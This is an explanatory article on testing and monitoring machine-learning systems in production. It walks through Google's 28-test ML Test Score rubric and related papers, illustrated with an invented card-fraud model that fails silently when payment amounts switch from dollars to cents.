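# Testing and monitoring machine-learning systems in production: the ML test score and other checklists

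## How a deployed model can fail without an error message

Companies use machine-learning models to detect card fraud, filter spam and recommend videos. Such a model is a function with numerical parameters learned from past data instead of rules written by hand. It is deployed, or in production, once people or other programs act on its predictions. Teams keep deployed models working largely by testing and monitoring them. Because a model can answer every request on time and in the right format but still give wrong answers, several groups have published lists of what teams should check. *The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck, Cai and colleagues, engineers at Google, presents the best-known list, which has 28 tests and a scoring rule. It followed an earlier workshop version.

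A feature is one input to a model, and a label is the correct answer for an example. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a house's features are three bedrooms, two bathrooms and an age of 15 years, and its label is its price, $345,000. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels of many past examples. After training comes serving, when the model makes predictions from new inputs. The correct labels are usually not available at that point, so the predictions can't be checked against them.

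### A card-fraud model and the system around it

Suppose a card company runs a model that flags fraudulent payments. For each payment, the model receives four features: the amount in dollars, the merchant's country, the hour, and the number of payments on the same card in the past day. It returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of fraud, and the company declines any payment that scores above 0.9.

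The label is whether the payment really was fraudulent. The company finds that out only when a customer reads a statement and disputes the charge, which takes weeks. So it waits eight weeks, counts a payment as legitimate if nobody has disputed it by then, and retrains the model every Sunday on payments at least that old. A declined payment never appears on a statement, so nobody disputes it and the company never gets a label for it.

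The model is a small part of an ML system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, defines such a system as everything that makes a model useful, including the data sources, the code that turns raw data into features, the servers, the application that uses the predictions, and the people who run the system and act on its results. At the card company, that means a payments database owned by another team, a program that counts each card's recent payments, the server that runs the model, the checkout software that declines a purchase, and the staff who handle disputes and so supply the labels.

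Model code is often 5% or less of a production system's codebase, according to *Production ML systems*, a page from Google's training course. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) had earlier suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of the learning software. The paper presents this as a judgement from experience and gives no line count, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, nearly everything that can go wrong around a model happens in the other parts of the system, which often belong to other teams.

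### From dollars to cents

One day, the team that owns the payments database switches the amount field from dollars to cents, because whole numbers avoid rounding errors. It tells the teams it knows use the field, but it doesn't know that the fraud team uses it too.

Since Tuesday, charges have reached the model in cents instead of dollars, so a $60 grocery bill arrives as 6,000. The model had learned from past data that very large charges are risky, and so are charges of a dollar or two at online shops, because thieves often test a stolen card number with a tiny purchase. The company now declines grocery purchases because the amounts appear very large. It approves a thief's $1.50 test charge because the amount arrives as 150, which resembles an ordinary purchase.

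The input is still a number, so the server doesn't crash and returns a score between 0 and 1 as quickly as ever. Engineers traditionally monitor software for response time, availability, throughput, use of computing resources and error rates, all of which could stay normal here. This is a silent failure, a fault that produces wrong outputs without a crash or an error message. Naveed and colleagues describe the general case, in which a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while its predictions get worse.

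A failure that produces no error message can still be detected. A graph of declined payments, if the company kept one, would jump on Tuesday afternoon, and customers would soon start calling. But the company might not connect those calls with a change in a database.

Late labels make it hard to catch failures by monitoring the model's accuracy. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) illustrates this with a timeline of three predictions. The first two are right, so measured accuracy is 100% once their labels arrive. The third is wrong, but measured accuracy stays at 100% until its label arrives, then drops to 67%. The card company can wait eight weeks for a label, and it never gets one for the declined grocery payments, because no dispute will ever show that they were legitimate.

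Weekly retraining does not help either. The next eight models train only on payments from before the switch, all in dollars, so they fail in the same way as the current one. The ninth training set contains the first payments in cents. From then on, the column mixes dollars and cents with nothing to distinguish them, and a value of 150 may mean $150 or $1.50. Even if the database team switches back, the fraud team still has to repair weeks of stored payments.

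The example is invented, but the type of fault is familiar. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on outages at Google, reports cases in which the format of the input data changed and nobody updated the model. Users got less useful suggestions and clicked on fewer of them. The guide concludes that most failures in large ML systems are basic rather than subtle. Google Cloud's *Guidelines for developing high quality ML solutions* point out that a model can also get worse even when nobody makes a mistake. For instance, when thieves change their habits, last year's patterns stop applying. Engineers call such changes drift, and detecting them requires different methods from those used to detect a wrong unit.

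### Why the ordinary tests pass

The card company's tests still pass on Wednesday, just as they did on Monday. Its unit tests run one small piece of code on a fixed input and compare the result with the expected one. They pass because the fraud team typed in the test amounts itself, in dollars. An integration test sends a sample payment through the whole chain and confirms that a score between 0 and 1 comes out, which it still does. The database team's tests pass too, because that team intended the amounts to be in cents.

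A unit mix-up would damage ordinary software too. An invoicing program that mistook cents for dollars would bill people a hundred times too much, so Shankar and Parameswaran go too far when they write that traditional software typically breaks only when there are infrastructure issues. But anyone can work out what the invoice should have been. If the sales tax is 8%, the tax on $50 is $4, and a programmer can write that down as a test before writing the program.

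Nobody can write down the right fraud score for a $42 payment made in Lisbon at two in the morning. If the company had a rule that gave the answer, it would program the rule instead of using a model. Sculley and colleagues argue more generally that engineers need machine learning in just those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in code without relying on outside data. Even the eventual label does not settle whether one score was correct. A payment that scored 0.13 and proved fraudulent may be one of the 13 in a hundred expected to be fraudulent at that score. The company can tell whether the scores are any good only by checking them over many payments.

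Breck and colleagues compare training a model to compiling a program. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file that a computer runs. Training is similar, they suggest, if both the code and the training data count as the source. Training data therefore needs testing just as code does, and engineers need ways to debug and monitor a trained model, as they already do with binaries, and to roll it back to an earlier version when something goes wrong.

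Most teams review changes to a model's code but not to its training data, even though both determine how the model behaves. For example, a programmer needs a colleague's approval to change one line of the fraud team's code, but the database team can alter a whole column of the training data without either team noticing.

The comparison is imperfect. A compiler stops with an error when the source is malformed, but a training program will accept almost any table of numbers, even one with mixed units, and produce a model. The comparison also leaves out the first eight weeks of the cents episode, when the training data were still correct but a model trained on amounts in dollars was receiving live inputs in cents. Engineers call this kind of mismatch between training and serving "skew". Testing the training data, however thoroughly, would not have caught it in those weeks, so the fraud team also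 had to check the live model's inputs.

### Tests, monitors and ways of listing them

A test checks that a stated condition holds, and it runs before a release or on a schedule. A monitor runs continually on the live system and raises an alert when a measure leaves its allowed range. Before each Sunday's model goes live, the card company might test that it catches at least 70% of the known frauds in a set of old payments kept out of training. The new model would pass this test on the Sunday after the switch, because the old payments are all in dollars. A monitor on the median payment amount, with an allowed range of 20 to 45, would raise an alert within minutes when the median jumped to around 3,000 on Tuesday.

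The same condition can often be used for both testing and monitoring. The company could check the median amount in the training table every Sunday and in the live payments all week. Breck and colleagues call all 28 of their items "tests", although seven are about monitoring.

A checklist is a fixed list of conditions or practices that a team checks its own system against. A rubric adds a rule for turning the answers into a score. A maturity level is a rank that a system or organisation reaches by meeting a full set of required practices. Suppose the list has three entries: monitoring payment amounts, being able to roll back a model, and reviewing every change to the model code. A company does the first and last but has never tried a rollback. Its checklist result is yes, no, yes. On a rubric with one point per entry, it scores two out of three. In a maturity model whose second level requires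 all three practices, it stays at the first level, as would a company that does none of them.

The ML test score is a rubric inspired by Test Certified, a program inside Google that set scored levels for how well teams tested their software in general. Breck and colleagues credit the program with getting many teams to adopt better habits.

### Technical debt

The items on the Google list address problems that earlier papers had described as technical debt. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hasty software work to borrowing money, because a team ships sooner but later has to do maintenance that a more careful design would have avoided. That extra maintenance is the technical debt. "Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt", a 2014 workshop paper by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, applied the idea to ML systems, and the longer 2015 paper developed it.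 The 2015 paper accepts that some debt is worth taking on but warns against hidden debt, which compounds unnoticed. It argues that ML systems are especially prone to hidden debt because they have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code as well as their own.

One of the problems it names, the "unstable data dependency", is almost exactly what happened in the cents episode. The model relies on an input that another team owns and may change at any time. Even an improvement to the input can make predictions worse, because a model trained on data that was always slightly off has fitted itself to the error. Compilers and similar tools can list which pieces of code depend on which others, but Sculley and colleagues found such tools far less common for data. That is how the database team could miss the fraud team when it announced its change. A team can protect itself by keeping a frozen copy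 of an input until it has checked the new version, but the model then works with older data.

In another of their examples, a company switches from old product numbers to new ones and leaves both in the model as features. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, but the model still relies on them for some products. In the version given in a 2016 summary of the workshop paper, regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything that used to work, do not detect the problem because no other part of the software still uses the old numbers.

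The 2015 paper also gives a reason why repairing one input at a time is so hard, which it sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When the values of one feature shift, the next training run may change the weight the model gives to all the others. Once payments in cents enter the card company's training data, the amount becomes a less reliable guide to fraud, and the model may rely more on the merchant's country. Scores then change even for payments with correct amounts. If the loans department has been quietly using fraud scores from a log file to set credit limits, those limits change too.

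The 2015 paper covers remedies in less detail. It recommends live monitoring because unit tests and end-to-end tests are not enough in a changing world. It suggests starting by comparing the distribution of predictions with that of the observed labels, limiting how many actions the system may take, and monitoring the systems that supply its data. A limit on declined payments per hour would have caught the cents switch on the first afternoon. The paper acknowledges that technical debt has no strict measure that a team could track over time, and it closes with questions for a team to ask itself, such as how quickly a new member can get up to speed.

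Breck and colleagues repeat a complaint that this earlier work identified problems but was "largely silent on how to address them". That is slightly unfair, given those three suggestions, and D. Sculley is an author of all three papers. The earlier two did not tell a team how much testing and monitoring is enough, which is the question that *What's your ML test score?*, the workshop version of the rubric, addresses. The Google engineers answered with a list of assertions, each either true or false of a system, so that a team that finds one false knows what to fix. They drew the list from their experience with production systems and checked it in interviews with the maintainers of 36 of them.

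## The 28 tests in the ML test score

Breck and colleagues sort their 28 assertions into four groups of seven, on data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. They recommend checking each assertion as often as possible. Most entries include a note on how to do the check, which matters because some assertions, such as "The model is debuggable", are vague on their own.

The engineers had in mind systems with supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. In these systems, the models train continuously on incoming data, often logs of what users do, and a server returns each prediction almost at once. The card-fraud model is close to this, though it retrains only weekly. Breck and colleagues expect most of the list to apply to other arrangements too, such as a model that a company trains rarely and installs on users' devices.

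*What's your ML test score?* leaves out general software practices, such as good unit-test coverage and a well-defined release process, because they aren't specific to machine learning, though it says teams still need them. The card company could therefore pass all 28 tests and still have badly tested checkout software. The paper also assumes that a team has a source-code repository, an automated testing framework and a way to run experiments that compare versions of the system. A small company without these would have to set them up before it could attempt much of the list.

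The table gives all 28 in shortened wording.

| Test | Failure it targets | How a team runs it |
|---|---|---|
| **Data 1.** A schema records what each feature should look like | Wrong values pass as normal | Write down ranges and expected frequencies |
| **Data 2.** Every feature helps | Features add upkeep but no accuracy | Retrain with each feature left out in turn |
| **Data 3.** No feature costs too much | Slow or fragile inputs bring tiny gains | Weigh the gain against delay, memory and reliance on other systems |
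| **Data 4.** Features obey the project's rules | A banned or abandoned input gets into a model | Have a program reject such models |
| **Data 5.** The pipeline protects privacy | Personal data leak through copies made for training | Check access to each copy, and check that deletions reach it |
| **Data 6.** New features go live quickly | The team cannot respond to change | Time the path from idea to production |
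| **Data 7.** Feature code has tests | A bug corrupts training and test data alike | Unit-test it on inputs with known answers |
| **Model 1.** Colleagues review every model specification | Nobody knows which code produced a live model | Require review and version control |
| **Model 2.** Offline metrics track live ones | Better scores bring users no benefit | Serve a deliberately worse model to a few users |
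| **Model 3.** The team has tuned the hyperparameters | Poor settings waste accuracy | Search over combinations of settings |
| **Model 4.** The team knows the effect of staleness | Retraining happens too rarely | Compare models of several ages |
| **Model 5.** No simpler model does better | Complexity brings no benefit | Compare with a small linear model |
| **Model 6.** Quality is sufficient on important slices | An average hides a failing group | Set limits for each slice |
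| **Model 7.** The team has tested for inclusion | The model serves some groups badly | Compare predictions across groups |
| **Infra 1.** Training is reproducible | Chance hides the effect of a code change | Train twice on the same data |
| **Infra 2.** Model code has unit tests | Coding errors surface only after long training | Train for one step on random data |
| **Infra 3.** A test covers the whole pipeline | An error in one stage breaks a later one | Run every stage automatically, on less data for speed |
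| **Infra 4.** A quality check precedes serving | A bad model goes live | Compare with fixed limits and with the last model |
| **Infra 5.** Engineers can trace one example | Nobody can explain an odd prediction | Build a tool that shows each step |
| **Infra 6.** A canary precedes full release | A new model fails on live servers or data | Give it a small share of traffic first |
| **Infra 7.** The team can roll back a model | A bad model stays live | Practise restoring the last version |
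| **Monitor 1.** The team hears of changes to its data sources | An input changes meaning without warning | Subscribe to announcements |
| **Monitor 2.** Inputs match the schema | Bad data enter training or serving | Alert on departures from the schema |
| **Monitor 3.** Training and serving compute the same features | Two programs calculate one feature differently | Log live values and compare |
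| **Monitor 4.** Models are not too old | Retraining stops unnoticed | Alert on the age of models and tables |
| **Monitor 5.** The model is numerically stable | Invalid numbers spread through the model | Alert on the first one |
| **Monitor 6.** Speed and memory use hold steady | The system slows down, suddenly or gradually | Track both by code, data and model version |
| **Monitor 7.** Quality holds up on live data | Live predictions get worse | Use prompt labels, human raters or average predictions |

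### Data

A schema lists expectations about the data in a form that a program can check. One of the paper's examples is that an adult's height is between one and ten feet. The fraud team's schema might require each amount to be positive and at most 10,000, the median amount in any hour to be between 20 and 45, the hour to be a whole number from 0 to 23, and the country to be on a list of codes.

After the switch to cents, the $60 grocery bill arrives as 6,000, which is still under the limit of 10,000. Only payments above $100 now exceed that limit, but the rule on the median fails within the hour. Google Cloud recommends checking for changes in the range of a numerical feature to catch this kind of error, such as a source switching from dollars to yen. A range check depends on enough values landing outside the range, so a rule on the distribution is a useful second check. But distribution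 rules can also fail when nothing has broken. Google Cloud's example is a rule that half of all payments are in cash, which fails once customers move to credit cards.

A team can take its limits from statistics on the training data and then adjust them. An engineer who has just seen those statistics may accept them too readily, so Breck and colleagues suggest writing down the expectations first and then comparing them with the data. For example, if the fraud team based its schema on a table that already mixed dollars and cents, the mixture would look normal.

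Google later built automatic data checks into TFX, its platform for ML pipelines. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of product teams used them on several petabytes of data a day. Several widely used tools also suggest rules from a sample of the data. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) says these suggestions are often too strict or too general, and an engineer who knows the data still has to edit them. In its invented example, a travel company's suggested rules reject a batch of bookings because of an unusual but valid location code, "GER". The rules miss the batch's real fault, which is that the revenue figures are all the same, so a program that divides by their standard deviation divides by zero.

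The tests of a feature's benefit and its overhead belong together. Suppose the fraud model catches 74% of known frauds with all four features and 73.9% without the hour. The hour adds almost nothing, yet the team has to maintain the code that supplies it. Leaving out one feature at a time can mislead when two features carry the same information, because dropping either changes little but dropping both would make the model worse. The workshop version included testing correlations between pairs of features, which would reveal the overlap, but the 2017 assertion no longer mentions them.

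A project may also forbid certain inputs, such as a person's age or any feature that its owners have abandoned. Engineers try out many features while developing a model, so Breck and colleagues want a program to enforce these rules on the features that reach production. They also want access to the training pipeline to be as restricted as access to the raw data, and a user's deletion request to apply to both the training data and any model trained on them. At the card company, the weekly retraining would produce a model that doesn't use the customer's data, provided that somebody had deleted the customer's rows from the training table.

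Highly efficient teams can take a new feature from idea to production in one or two months, even in large global systems. The fraud team would struggle to match that. If it starts logging a new input today, such as the type of shop, the first labelled examples with that input will arrive in eight weeks, unless the team can reconstruct past values from other records. Breck and colleagues accept that speed can conflict with privacy controls and say that privacy should take priority.

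The last data test covers the code that computes features. A unit test for the program that counts a card's payments in the past day would give it a handful of payments with known times, including one from 25 hours ago, and check the total. If the program wrongly counted that payment, the same error would be in both the training data and the evaluation data, so the evaluation would look consistent and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

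### Model development

An offline metric is one a team can compute from stored data, such as the share of known frauds a model catches. The card company ultimately cares about the money it loses to thieves and the genuine purchases it declines. Breck and colleagues want a team to know how its offline metric relates to these results, and suggest using a deliberately worse model to find out.

The fraud team might train a copy of its model without the count of recent payments. On old data, this copy catches 66% of frauds instead of 74%. The team then runs a randomised comparison, called an A/B experiment, using the worse copy on a random 1% of cards for two weeks and waiting eight weeks for disputes. If losses are $1.30 a card in the test group and $1.10 elsewhere, eight points on the offline metric are worth about 20 cents a card. If a large enough experiment finds no difference, raising the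 offline score further may be a waste of effort.

Testing a deliberately worse model saves engineers the wait for a better one, which may take months. But it gives some real customers weaker protection, which is a good reason to keep the experiment small. The result may also not apply to improvements. *Learning to Match* (2018) describes models for which "good enough" accuracy already provides most of the commercial value. A team that degraded such a model might see a clear loss and wrongly expect an equal gain from improving it. The paper also points out that a new model can only have an effect where it disagrees with the old one. If two fraud models reach different decisions on 0.2% of payments, the change could affect only 200 payments in an experiment on 100,000.

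Other companies have run versions of this test. *An Ensemble-based Approach to Click-Through Rate Prediction for Promoted Listings at Etsy* (2017) describes how the online marketplace launched models that were better or worse offline than its current one, then checked which offline metrics best indicated clicks and revenue. Because it tested both kinds, the company didn't have to assume that a better model would raise online results as much as a worse one lowered them. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, used a single model to serve several groups of shoppers at the retailer OTTO, with different offline performance for each group. They found offline metrics that aligned with clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold.

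Deliberately switching off features can also show which parts of the surrounding software matter. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a tool that suggests code as programmers type, and reports experiments that switched off one editor feature at a time for randomly chosen users. Without the feature that reveals a suggestion gradually as it arrives, users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions. Switching off a change to how the editor displayed edits made no significant difference. In another experiment, removing a built-in delay made suggestions appear 8.9% sooner on average, but users did not accept significantly more of them.

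Staleness is the loss of quality that comes from serving a model trained on old data. To measure it, the fraud team could keep several old models and give each a small random share of cards over the same weeks. Suppose the newest model catches 74% of frauds, one four weeks older catches 73%, one twelve weeks older catches 71%, and one a year older catches 58%. If the company can tolerate a loss of three points, it can retrain every twelve weeks instead of every Sunday, and it should raise an alert if a model gets older than that. This test cannot measure the quality lost to the eight-week wait for labels, because the company has no fresher model to include.

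A slice is a subset of the data, such as one country's users, on which a team measures quality separately. Breck and colleagues describe a case in which accuracy improves by 1% overall but drops by 50% in one country. For example, if a country accounts for 1% of payments and its accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, a gain of about 1.5 percentage points everywhere else would still raise the total by a point. Breck and colleagues say that such a drop often comes from a data collection fault that causes an important part of the training data to go missing or arrive late.

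"The ML Test Score" suggests setting two limits on the error for each slice of the data before a release. The error must stay below an absolute threshold, such as 5%, and must not rise by more than a set amount, such as 1 percentage point, over the previous model. Each limit catches failures that the other misses. If the error on Portuguese payments jumps from 1% to 4.8% in a week, it stays under the absolute threshold but exceeds the limit on increases. If it starts at 2% and rises by 0.9 points every Sunday, each new model stays within the limit on increases, but the fourth exceeds the absolute threshold, at 5.6%.

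Breck and colleagues don't discuss how large a slice has to be. In a country with 200 payments in the evaluation data, two extra mistakes raise the error rate by one percentage point, so the relative limit would sometimes block a good model by chance.

The test for inclusion applies slices to groups of people whom a model might treat unfairly. A team looks for features that correlate strongly with protected categories and checks whether predictions differ materially between groups. The card company has no field for national origin, but the merchant's country could partly stand in for it, because people who send money home or shop on visits to family may use merchants in particular countries.

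The other tests in this group are more routine. Code review and version control let a team re-run training with the same code after an incident. The fraud team would need to do this after repairing its stored payments. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the model, and a grid search tries combinations of them systematically. Comparing the model with a very simple one shows whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. It also checks the pipeline because, according to Google Cloud, a model that cannot beat a simple baseline has a fundamental problem.

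### Infrastructure

Models often learn by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly measures the error on some examples and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce it. Training can take hours or days, so it is a slow way to find a coding mistake. Breck and colleagues recommend a unit test that trains the model for a single step on random data.

The fraud team might generate 32 payments with random labels and random values for the four features, then run one training step. If the code supplies three columns where the model needs four, the program will probably stop with an error within seconds instead of partway through Sunday's training. Breck and colleagues found this test "quite powerful" against common mistakes in using ML libraries. But random payments contain no information about fraud, so the test cannot show whether the model learns anything useful. To check that, a team can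 train for a few steps and see whether the model's error falls, or train on a tiny dataset and see whether the model can memorise it.

"The ML Test Score" advises against "golden tests", in which a team trains a model partway and compares it with a saved copy from an earlier run. Chance or a harmless change to the code can alter the result. When the test fails, the engineer learns that some numbers differ but gets little help in finding out why. People then tend to replace the saved copy without investigating, so the test no longer catches bugs.

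Training is partly random because the starting values are random and parallel processors can handle the data in a different order each time. If a team can remove this randomness, training twice on the same data gives identical models, which makes code changes easy to check. The fraud team could rewrite its payment counter to run faster, train once with the old code and once with the new, and confirm that the two models match. Deep-learning systems often produce different models even with a fixed random seed, the number that determines the random choices. Breck and colleagues suggest combining several models to reduce the variation, and Google suggests averaging several training runs.

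An automatic check should approve or block a new model before it affects live traffic. Fixed limits on overall quality catch a slow decline over many versions, and a tighter comparison with the previous model catches a sudden drop. Engineers have to set the fixed limits from experience. Google notes in its course that they cannot write a test for a model's error before training, because they first have to discover what error is achievable.

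A canary release gives a new version a small share of live traffic before it gets the rest. The fraud team might start with 1% of payments, compare the new model's decline rate and response time with the old model's, and raise the share in stages. Tests on old data cannot fully predict how a model will behave on today's payments, and a canary limits the damage if it behaves badly.

It also exposes mismatches between a model and the server that runs it, which can arise when teams update their training code more often than their servers. In the paper's example, a library replaces version 0.1 of a low-level operation with a faster version 0.2. A newly trained model then needs version 0.2, and a server that has only version 0.1 cannot load it.

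A team can find this problem before any customer does by loading the model on a test copy of the production server. TensorFlow's *The InfraValidator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a tool that automates this. It starts an isolated server, loads the model, and can send it sample requests. It checks only whether the requests succeed, not whether the predictions are right, and it is reliable only if the team has configured the isolated server like the production server. A separate evaluation determines whether the model is good enough to release, according to TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component*, which covers the next stage of the pipeline.

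A canary is less useful when labels arrive late. In the first hours, the card company can see how many payments the new model declines, but not how many of those declines are mistakes. A canary also wouldn't have revealed the switch to cents, because both the old and new models would have received the wrong amounts.

Even a full live experiment can miss a fault. In one test of a Copilot model, none of the company's guardrail metrics got significantly worse, but staff who kept using the model noticed a recurring error in how it inserted code. Breck and colleagues would rather catch problems in unit or integration tests, because a canary release tends to reveal them long after the engineering decisions that caused them. Canary releases also need to be easy to run. One team without supporting software told Breck and colleagues that its only canary release had been so painful that it would never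 do another.

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a further precaution, shadow testing, in which a candidate model receives the same live inputs as the current one but its outputs are only logged. By 2025, the company did this for over 75% of its critical uses of live predictions. A shadow test can expose bad predictions without harming anyone, but it cannot show how customers would react to the new model because they never see its decisions.

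Rolling back a model is an emergency procedure, so Breck and colleagues want operators to practise it under normal conditions. In the cents episode, a rollback would not have helped at first, because every earlier model had also learned from amounts in dollars. It became useful after the ninth Sunday, when the newest model had trained on a mixture of dollars and cents. Once the database team had switched back to dollars, the company could restore a model trained only on dollars while it repaired the stored payments.

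Uber rolls back automatically when error rates, response times or processor use exceed their limits during a release. These metrics mostly measure server health. A model could wrongly decline thousands of grocery purchases without exceeding any of the limits, so somebody would still need to look at the predictions and decide to roll back.

A wrong prediction is easier to explain if an engineer can follow a single example through the system. A tool for this would let someone at the card company enter the declined $60 purchase and see the amount appear as 6,000 at the first step. The test of the whole pipeline runs automatically from assembling the training data to deploying the model, because a mistake at one stage may cause trouble only several stages later.

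### Monitoring

The seven monitoring tests check whether the system keeps working after launch. One checks that the team hears about changes to the systems that supply its data. Breck and colleagues tell teams to read the announcements from each source and to make sure that the people who run it know who uses their data. If the fraud team had told the database team that it used their data, the database team would have known to warn it about the switch to cents. These steps take very little effort, but they fail if nobody reads the announcements.

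Two more assertions are that the data match the schema in both training and serving, and that each feature has the same value in both for the same example. The second can fail even when every value looks reasonable. To produce training data, the card company might run a nightly program that counts recent payments by reading the whole database, while its live server keeps a running tally for speed. If only one of them counts declined attempts, the model receives a different quantity in use from the one it was trained on.

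Another test checks that the model is not too old, using the staleness curve to set the limit. Breck and colleagues recommend tracking age at every stage of the pipeline, so engineers can see where retraining has stalled, and tracking the age of any tables behind the features. The fraud team, for example, might use a list of the merchants with the most disputes. If the program that rebuilds the list stops running, the model can be a day old while one of its inputs is months out of date. When someone retrains a model by hand only once or twice a year, there is also a risk that the engineer who knows how to do it will leave.

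The model must also be numerically stable. Calculations such as zero divided by zero produce NaN ("not a number"), and most further arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN. Training can continue without an error message while NaNs spread, so teams should raise an alert at the first one. They should also check that training speed, response time, throughput and memory use have not got worse. Breck and colleagues add that teams should break these figures down by data and model version as well as by code version.

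The last test checks that the quality of predictions on live data has not dropped. In advertising, a team can check this almost immediately, because the system records whether a user clicked. Where labels come late, a team can pay people to label a sample of live inputs, or check whether the average prediction is close to the usual average outcome.

### From the workshop version to the 2017 paper

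D. Sculley presented *What's your ML test score?* at the 2016 workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. It already had four groups of seven tests, on the same subjects and in the same order as the 2017 version. The 2017 version rewords the instructions as assertions, halves the points for each test, and adds the interviews with Google teams. It also adds much of the practical detail, including the example thresholds for slices, the single training step, the warning about golden tests, and the advice to practise rollbacks.

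Some tests changed in substance. The first data test originally required checking that each feature's distribution matched expectations, and later required writing a schema that other checks can use. A ban on features that someone had judged unsuitable was expanded into a test covering all the project's rules about data. The test for "implicit bias" became one for "considerations of inclusion", with more specific advice on what to examine.

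The change to the first monitoring test is less clearly an improvement. The workshop version covered instability in the data sources, including the question of which alert would fire if a data centre stopped sending data. The later paper still mentions partial outages, but its advice is to follow announcements, and outages aren't announced in advance. A team that follows the 2017 wording has to rely on its schema checks to detect one.

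### What the list leaves out

None of the 28 tests is aimed at label leakage, in which information about the correct answer gets into the features. Google's course now includes a check for it and gives the example of a model that predicts whether a new patient has cancer. One feature is the hospital's name, which hints at the answer because some hospitals specialise in cancer. The model does very well on past patients but fails on new ones, because most have not yet been assigned to a hospital. Comparing training and serving values would reveal that the hospital field is often empty, but only after launch.

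Among the teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed, those working only with images or audio felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them. A schema can require a customer's age to be below 120, but it is hard to set a useful expectation for the brightness of one pixel. Breck and colleagues replied that such teams should still inspect their raw data by hand and use methods that show which parts of an input influenced a prediction. If every photograph of a damaged parcel came from the same warehouse, for instance, a model might learn to recognise the warehouse floor instead of the damage.

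Other teams had no labels or could get them only at great expense, which made it hard to measure staleness or to validate a model before release. One group could not feasibly pay people to label its dataset because the data was so varied. It wrote a simple heuristic to produce labels and trained a model on them. Human raters judged the heuristic good and the trained model much better. But the list has no tests for a heuristic that supplies the labels. A mistake in the heuristic affects both the training and evaluation labels, so a model that reproduces the mistake will score well.

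## How the score is calculated and what it measures

A team scores zero, half a point or one point on each of the 28 tests. It gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting and distributing the results, and the full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. For example, if an engineer on the fraud team compares the payments table with the schema by hand and keeps the result to herself, the team gets nothing. If she writes it up and circulates it, the team gets half a point. If she then schedules the comparison to run every hour, the team gets one point.

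The team adds up the points in each of the four sections, which gives four totals between 0 and 7. The ML test score is the lowest of those totals. A system with a score of *s* has between 4*s* and *s* + 21 points overall, because each of the other three sections has between *s* and 7 points. The table lists Breck and colleagues' score bands, in shortened wording, with the range of total points that each allows.

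| Score | Interpretation | Possible total out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More a research project than a production system | 0 to 21 |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but perhaps serious holes in reliability | 2 to 22 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first pass at the basics, which may need more investment | 6 to 23 |
| Above 2, up to 3 | "Reasonably tested", with possible room for more automation | 10 to 24 |
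| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing and monitoring, fit for mission-critical systems | 14 to 26 |
| Above 5 | Exceptional automated testing and monitoring | 22 to 28 |

Suppose the card company has 5 points for data, 4.5 for model development, 6 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring, where its only check is an automatic alert on slow responses. Its points total 16.5 out of 28, but its score is 1. A smaller lender with 2.5 points in every section has only 10 points in total but scores 2.5, which counts as reasonably tested. A system with 22 points could be in any band except the bottom one, depending on how the points are spread across the sections.

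The workshop version, *What's your ML test score?*, gave one point for a manual test and two for an automated one. Its top two bands were 7 to 10 and "12+", so a score of 11 had no description. The equivalent score is now 5.5, which counts as exceptional.

The descriptions still don't always match the scores. A team that ran all 28 tests by hand would get 3.5 in every section, which falls in the band for "strong levels of automated testing and monitoring".

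### Why the lowest section sets the score

Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they believe all four sections are important, and a team can't raise its score without attending to all of them. The card company, for example, earns many of its points from checks that it runs before releasing a model, which can't detect a database change between releases. Adding more of these checks would raise a simple total but would not make up for the missing monitors.

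*The Agent Test Score* (Varanovich, 2026) gives a stronger justification for using the minimum, that "a system is only as reliable as its weakest area". Varanovich, a vice-president of engineering at Flo Health, applies the same points, minimum and bands to AI agents, programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks. The claim goes too far, because the sections overlap. If the fraud team has no unit test for its payment counter, a bug there might still show up in a canary release or in a monitor on live predictions. Strong infrastructure and monitoring therefore give some protection against weak data tests, but the minimum doesn't reflect that protection.

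A system can have a high total score and still rate poorly under a stricter rule. In a sample assessment from Booking.com's *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025), a system scores 84 out of 100 for quality but reaches only level 1 of 5 for maturity.

Breck and colleagues acknowledge that one person's work often doesn't raise the final score, because that score is the minimum across sections. An engineer who looks after the card company's infrastructure could raise the infrastructure section to a perfect 7, and the company would still score 1. They wrote that they did not yet know how this would affect adoption.

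Yet "The ML Test Score" also defends giving every test the same number of points by saying that "choosing any test to implement will raise the score". Any test does raise its section's total, but it raises the final score only if that section is the single lowest. If the card company automates a check on its inputs, its monitoring total and final score both rise from 1 to 2. The lender's four sections are tied at 2.5, so one newly automated test raises one section to 3.5 but leaves the score at 2.5. The lender needs at least four improvements, one in each section, to reach 3.

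Taking the lowest section score as the final score also penalizes teams for whom some tests make little sense, such as those that work only with images. The scoring rule doesn't provide for leaving out tests that don't apply. If only three of the data tests suited a team's system, its score could never rise above 3, however good its monitoring was.

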